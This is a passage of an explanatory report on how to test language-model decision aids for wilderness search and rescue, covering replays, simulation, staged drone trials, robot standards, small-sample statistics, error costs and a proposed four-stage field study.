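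In a replay, testers give the model what planners knew at each point of a past search and compare its choices with what happened. The clues and confusion are real, but the records cover only the ground that people searched. If the model sends a drone to the ridge when the teams were in the valley, nobody knows what the drone would have photographed. The model's training data may also include the outcome of the search. Half of the Notre Dame vignettes come from searches reported in the news, so a replay should use unpublished records or searches that took place after the model's training.

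Simulation gives decisions consequences, because a drone that flies the wrong way uses up its time. The ESARBench simulator also lets snow build up on the ground. But Zhang and colleagues divide each incident into snapshots in which the people and clues stay still, so the benchmark can't test how a model copes with a hiker who keeps walking. As printed, its scoring formulas also subtract nothing for false reports, although a real team could waste hours checking them.

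Live use is the only test with real families, tired coordinators and a person whose location nobody knows. Because the location is unknown, live use often can't reveal the model's errors. If the model marks the backpack as irrelevant and the search fails, the team may never learn whose backpack it was. News stories about successful finds are little help because they omit how many searches used the same software and found nobody.

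### A staged mission with mannequins and smoke

A staged trial uses real aircraft in real weather, but the organisers know where all the targets are, so they can count every miss and false alarm.

In one such trial, Mondal, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration*, set out mannequins, smoke sources and hazard cones on a test ground of 50 by 50 metres. A drone used a wheeled robot as its landing pad and charging station. The software had no information about where the hazards were and divided the area into cells the size of the camera's view. The drone photographed each cell, and GPT-4o gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the photo showed a hazard, such as a victim, smoke or fire.

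The researchers report that the system identified "multiple" hazards. They don't say how many they had placed, how many GPT-4o missed or how often it raised a false alarm, so the trial gives no detection rate. GPT-4o's answers didn't change the drone's route, because a separate planning program had already chosen one that covered every cell. The trial therefore tested whether the equipment works together and whether GPT-4o can recognise a staged hazard, but it did not test a field decision.

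The flying was better documented. In a related run with six fixed targets and winds of 12 to 24 km/h, the drone kept close to its planned times and stayed within its 90-second limit per flight. A person landed it manually on the robot, and a 30-second wait simulated recharging.

In a simulation, Mondal and colleagues added gusts and GPS errors, slowed the drone by 15 percent and looked at flights planned to last more than 80 seconds. A program that revised the route during the flight reduced the share that ran past the 90-second limit from 83 percent to 20 percent. The paper doesn't give the number of flights, so these percentages could come from as few as six flights without the program and five with it.

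The trial covered a small area, which limits how far its results apply to a wilderness search. The largest region in the Notre Dame tests is more than 26,000 times as big as the trial area. A mannequin on flat grass, seen from seven metres up, is also far easier to recognise than a person lying under trees.

### Standards for robots and pilots

NIST, the US standards agency, develops standard tests for rescue robots, and ASTM International, a standards organisation, publishes them. ASTM International's *Subcommittee E54.09 on Response Robots* lists 24 standards and 28 proposals, which cover abilities such as climbing stairs, crossing sand, keeping a radio link and reading fine detail through a camera. None of the titles is about judging a clue or choosing where to search. A suitable standard could exist elsewhere, since ASTM International's *ASTM Subcommittee E54.09* mentions separate committees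 for search and rescue and for unmanned aircraft.

The test method whose title comes closest to this subject is ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Ground Response Robot Capabilities*, which covers "search tasks". A person steers a robot through difficult terrain to inspect objects, which tests the robot, its controls and its operator. A newer method for drones, ASTM International's *Standard Test Method for Evaluating Aerial Response Robot Capabilities* (2025), covers landing and take-off. It assumes that a remote pilot controls most functions, but testers can also use it to evaluate autonomous behaviour. Even then, it would test only the drone's ability to land, not the decision to fly there.

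Some of the methods would work well for testing a model's decisions. The maze test in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021) scores finding a target separately from identifying it. In 2011 results, robots found between 65 and 100 percent of the 20 targets and identified between 26 and 100 percent of those they found. A clue pipeline needs the same two scores, one for the detector and one for the relevance rating.

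NIST encourages operators to practise its tests, which it says "are not intended to surprise anybody", but this principle would have to change for language models. Practice makes sense for a stair test, because a robot that passes after practising can still climb stairs. A language model trained on the vignettes, however, may only have memorised the answers, so it should be tested on cases that were not in its training data.

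### What 57 correct answers out of 60 can show

NIST also prints a rule for small samples on its test forms. To show 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence, a robot needs 10 repetitions without a fault, 20 with one fault or 30 with three. A robot that succeeds 80 percent of the time has only an 11 percent chance of completing 10 repetitions without a fault (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so 10 successes in a row suggest a success rate above 80 percent.

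The Notre Dame pipeline judged 57 of 60 clues correctly, an error rate of 5 percent. If the clues were independent cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rate would run from about 1 to 14 percent.

The pipeline also raised no false alarms on ten irrelevant clues, but with so few clues, the 95 percent interval for its false-alarm rate extends to about 31 percent. A pipeline with that rate would still get all ten right 2.5 percent of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025), and a 95 percent interval conventionally leaves out 2.5 percent at each end.

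A team that only wants to show that the error rate is below some limit, p, can put the whole 5 percent at one end. It then needs enough error-free trials, n, that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

A team needs 299 trials without an error to support a claim that a model's error rate is below 1 percent. It has to fix the number of trials in advance, because if it keeps testing until it gets 299 correct answers in a row, it will eventually get them even if the model's error rate is higher.

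### Why repeated runs are not separate cases

These calculations assume that each trial is independent. But the 60 clue judgements come from only ten vignettes, and a model that misjudges campfire smoke in one version of a vignette is likely to misjudge it in the next. The formula for a panel of models that share errors also applies to repeated tests of one vignette. If the average correlation between results were 0.5, an illustrative figure, six results from one vignette would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and all 60 judgements to about 17.

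Counting whole vignettes avoids guessing the correlation. The pipeline made no errors on eight of the ten. The 95 percent interval for how often it would complete a new vignette without an error is about 44 to 97 percent, which is too wide to help a search team much.

The same problem is worse when a test repeats one prompt many times. Han and colleagues calculated that even 100 correct answers in 100 runs are compatible with an error rate as high as 3.6 percent. (A few of their other intervals are misprinted. For 98 correct answers, they give 82 to 95 percent, but the correct interval is 93 to 99.8 percent.) The 3.6 percent applies only to the prompt tested, and another thousand runs wouldn't reveal an error the model makes on a different prompt.

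Running the same case repeatedly is useful for measuring how often a model contradicts itself. But with 3,000 runs, a team would learn much more from running 300 cases ten times each than from running 30 cases 100 times. The 600 tasks in ESARBench come from only 12 incidents, so for predicting performance on a new incident, the effective number of cases may be closer to 12 than to 600.

### How a high average hides the costly errors

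Five-sixths of the clues in the Notre Dame test were relevant. In a real search, most objects a drone photographs are probably litter or belong to somebody else. Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 objects, of which 50 are relevant. A program that dismissed every object would miss all 50 and still be right 95 percent of the time, the same accuracy as the pipeline.

The pipeline's results are compatible with very different performance on those 1,000 objects. At its measured rate, it would recognise 47 of the 50 genuine clues. If it never raised a false alarm, every object it passed on would be a genuine clue. If its false alarm rate were 31 percent, it would also pass on about 295 irrelevant objects, and only about one in seven of the objects it passed on would be genuine clues. The test included only ten irrelevant clues, which is too few to tell which of these false alarm rates is closer to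 the true one.

Ranking two systems by accuracy can even put the worse one first. In this example, as in the earlier ones, a missed lead delays the search by 120 minutes and a wasted redirection delays it by 20.

| | Missed leads | Wasted redirections | Accuracy | Search time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses everything | 50 | 0 | 95% | 6,000 minutes |
| Pipeline with a 10% false alarm rate | 3 | 95 | 90% | 2,260 minutes |

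The less accurate system loses less than half as much time as the more accurate one. A test report should therefore give the two error rates separately, along with the number of genuine and irrelevant clues in the test. The rarest and most harmful errors, such as wrongly moving the last known point, need their own test cases, because a random sample may contain none.

### When a result expires

NIST's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* tells testers to keep the robot in the same configuration for the whole set of tests. Otherwise, a team could fit large wheels for the sand test and small ones for the stairs, and no single configuration would have achieved all the scores.

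For a clue pipeline, the configuration includes the model version, the prompts, the advice library, the detector and the gate's thresholds, and changing any of them can change the decisions. If the Notre Dame researchers add guidance about smoke to the library, as they suggest, the score of 57 out of 60 will apply only to the old pipeline. The new one will probably do better on smoke, but the added guidance could displace other advice, because the pipeline retrieves only five entries at a time.

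Replacing the model is a much bigger change. Most of the results for the Notre Dame pipeline and CAIRN come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of how a late-2026 model would perform in the same system. The newer model might make far fewer errors, but it might also make new ones, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in the evacuation task.

A team can test an updated model without starting over by running the old and new versions on the same cases and looking at where they differ. Suppose that in 300 cases, the new version corrects 12 of the old one's errors and makes 4 new ones. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8 percent of the time, so this is only moderate evidence of an improvement. The coordinator should read the four new errors before switching. If all four are clues that the new version wrongly dismissed, the old version may be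 the safer choice.

The cases also have to stay private. The Notre Dame researchers have put all their tests online, which lets others check their work, but later models may then train on the answers.

### What evidence is missing

The published tests leave five gaps.

| Missing evidence | What exists now | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels for which plans were inappropriate | The Notre Dame gate's verdicts, with no expert judgement of the same plans | Whether the gate stops the right plans |
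| Error rates of coordinators reviewing a model's plans | Experiments in medicine, emergency dispatch and evacuation | Whether sending a plan to a person is worth the delay |
| Coordinators working alone on the same cases | No such baseline in the tests of the Notre Dame pipeline, the Cal Poly check or ESARBench | Whether the model does better or worse than current practice |
| Incident reports from systems in use | News stories, mostly about successful finds | Which failures occur outside the laboratory |
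| Prospective trials, which follow new searches from the start | Tests on written, simulated, staged or past cases | Whether searches with the model go better |

The expert labels should come first, because without them nobody can calculate the other error rates.

Incident reports would be the easiest evidence to collect, but teams would also have to record how many decisions the system made in total. Ten reports of dismissed clues could mean a dangerous system if it had assessed 100 clues, or a very good one if it had assessed 100,000. Teams should also report errors that a coordinator caught in time, because these are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses.

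### A study that would supply it

One study could fill most of these gaps in four stages, with the system's configuration frozen during each stage.

1. **Label real decisions.** Several agencies supply 300 decision points, each from a different unpublished search, with only the information available at the time. The model and a group of coordinators working alone each propose a plan. Three other experienced coordinators then judge every plan without knowing who proposed it or how the search ended. A plan counts as inappropriate if at least two of them would have rejected it.
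2. **Test the reviewers.** The researchers randomly assign new coordinators to work alone, to see the model's plan first, or to make their own decision before seeing it. The model's plans include known bad ones, and radio calls interrupt the work.
3. **Hide objects in the field.** Organisers place matching belongings and similar-looking decoys in forests, on scree and beside water. The drone crew doesn't know where they are. This measures the detector's misses as well as the model's.
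4. **Follow live searches.** At first, the system runs silently and the coordinator doesn't see its output. If its errors are acceptable, the researchers randomly choose the searches in which the coordinator sees its advice.

The silent stage raises an ethical problem, because the model may spot a clue that everyone else has missed. A separate observer should watch its output and tell the coordinator about anything that might save a life. The researchers would count each interruption as a result, since it shows what the model could have added.

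| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate decisions | Share of decisions that the expert panel rejects |
| Missed leads | Share of genuine clues in the images that nobody followed, including those the detector missed |
| Wasted redirections | Number per flight hour, and minutes of searching lost |
| Accepted precision and coverage | Share of plans passed without review that the panel approves, and share of all plans passed this way |
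| Reviewers' corrections | Share of bad plans stopped, and share of good plans wrongly overturned |
| Delay | Time from photograph to action, including the wait for a reviewer |
| Search result | Time until the person is found, and the person's condition |

The reviewer experiment is feasible. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in inappropriate decisions from 20 to 10 percent requires about 200 independent decisions per group. If each coordinator makes 20 decisions, and decisions by the same coordinator have a correlation of 0.05, the number rises to about 390, or roughly 20 coordinators per group.

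The live trial is much harder because most searches already end quickly. If 81 percent of missing people are located within 12 hours, as in the US figures, detecting a rise to 86 percent would take about 860 searches per group. Detecting a difference in survival would probably take even more. The main outcome should therefore be inappropriate decisions, which can occur several times in one search, and the secondary outcome should be the time taken to find the person.

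The original model would probably be replaced before a trial of more than 1,700 searches ended. The researchers could add new versions during the trial if each first passed a test on the labelled cases from the first stage, and report the results for each version separately. The trial as a whole would then measure the effect of giving coordinators a tested and regularly updated system, which is what a search team would buy.
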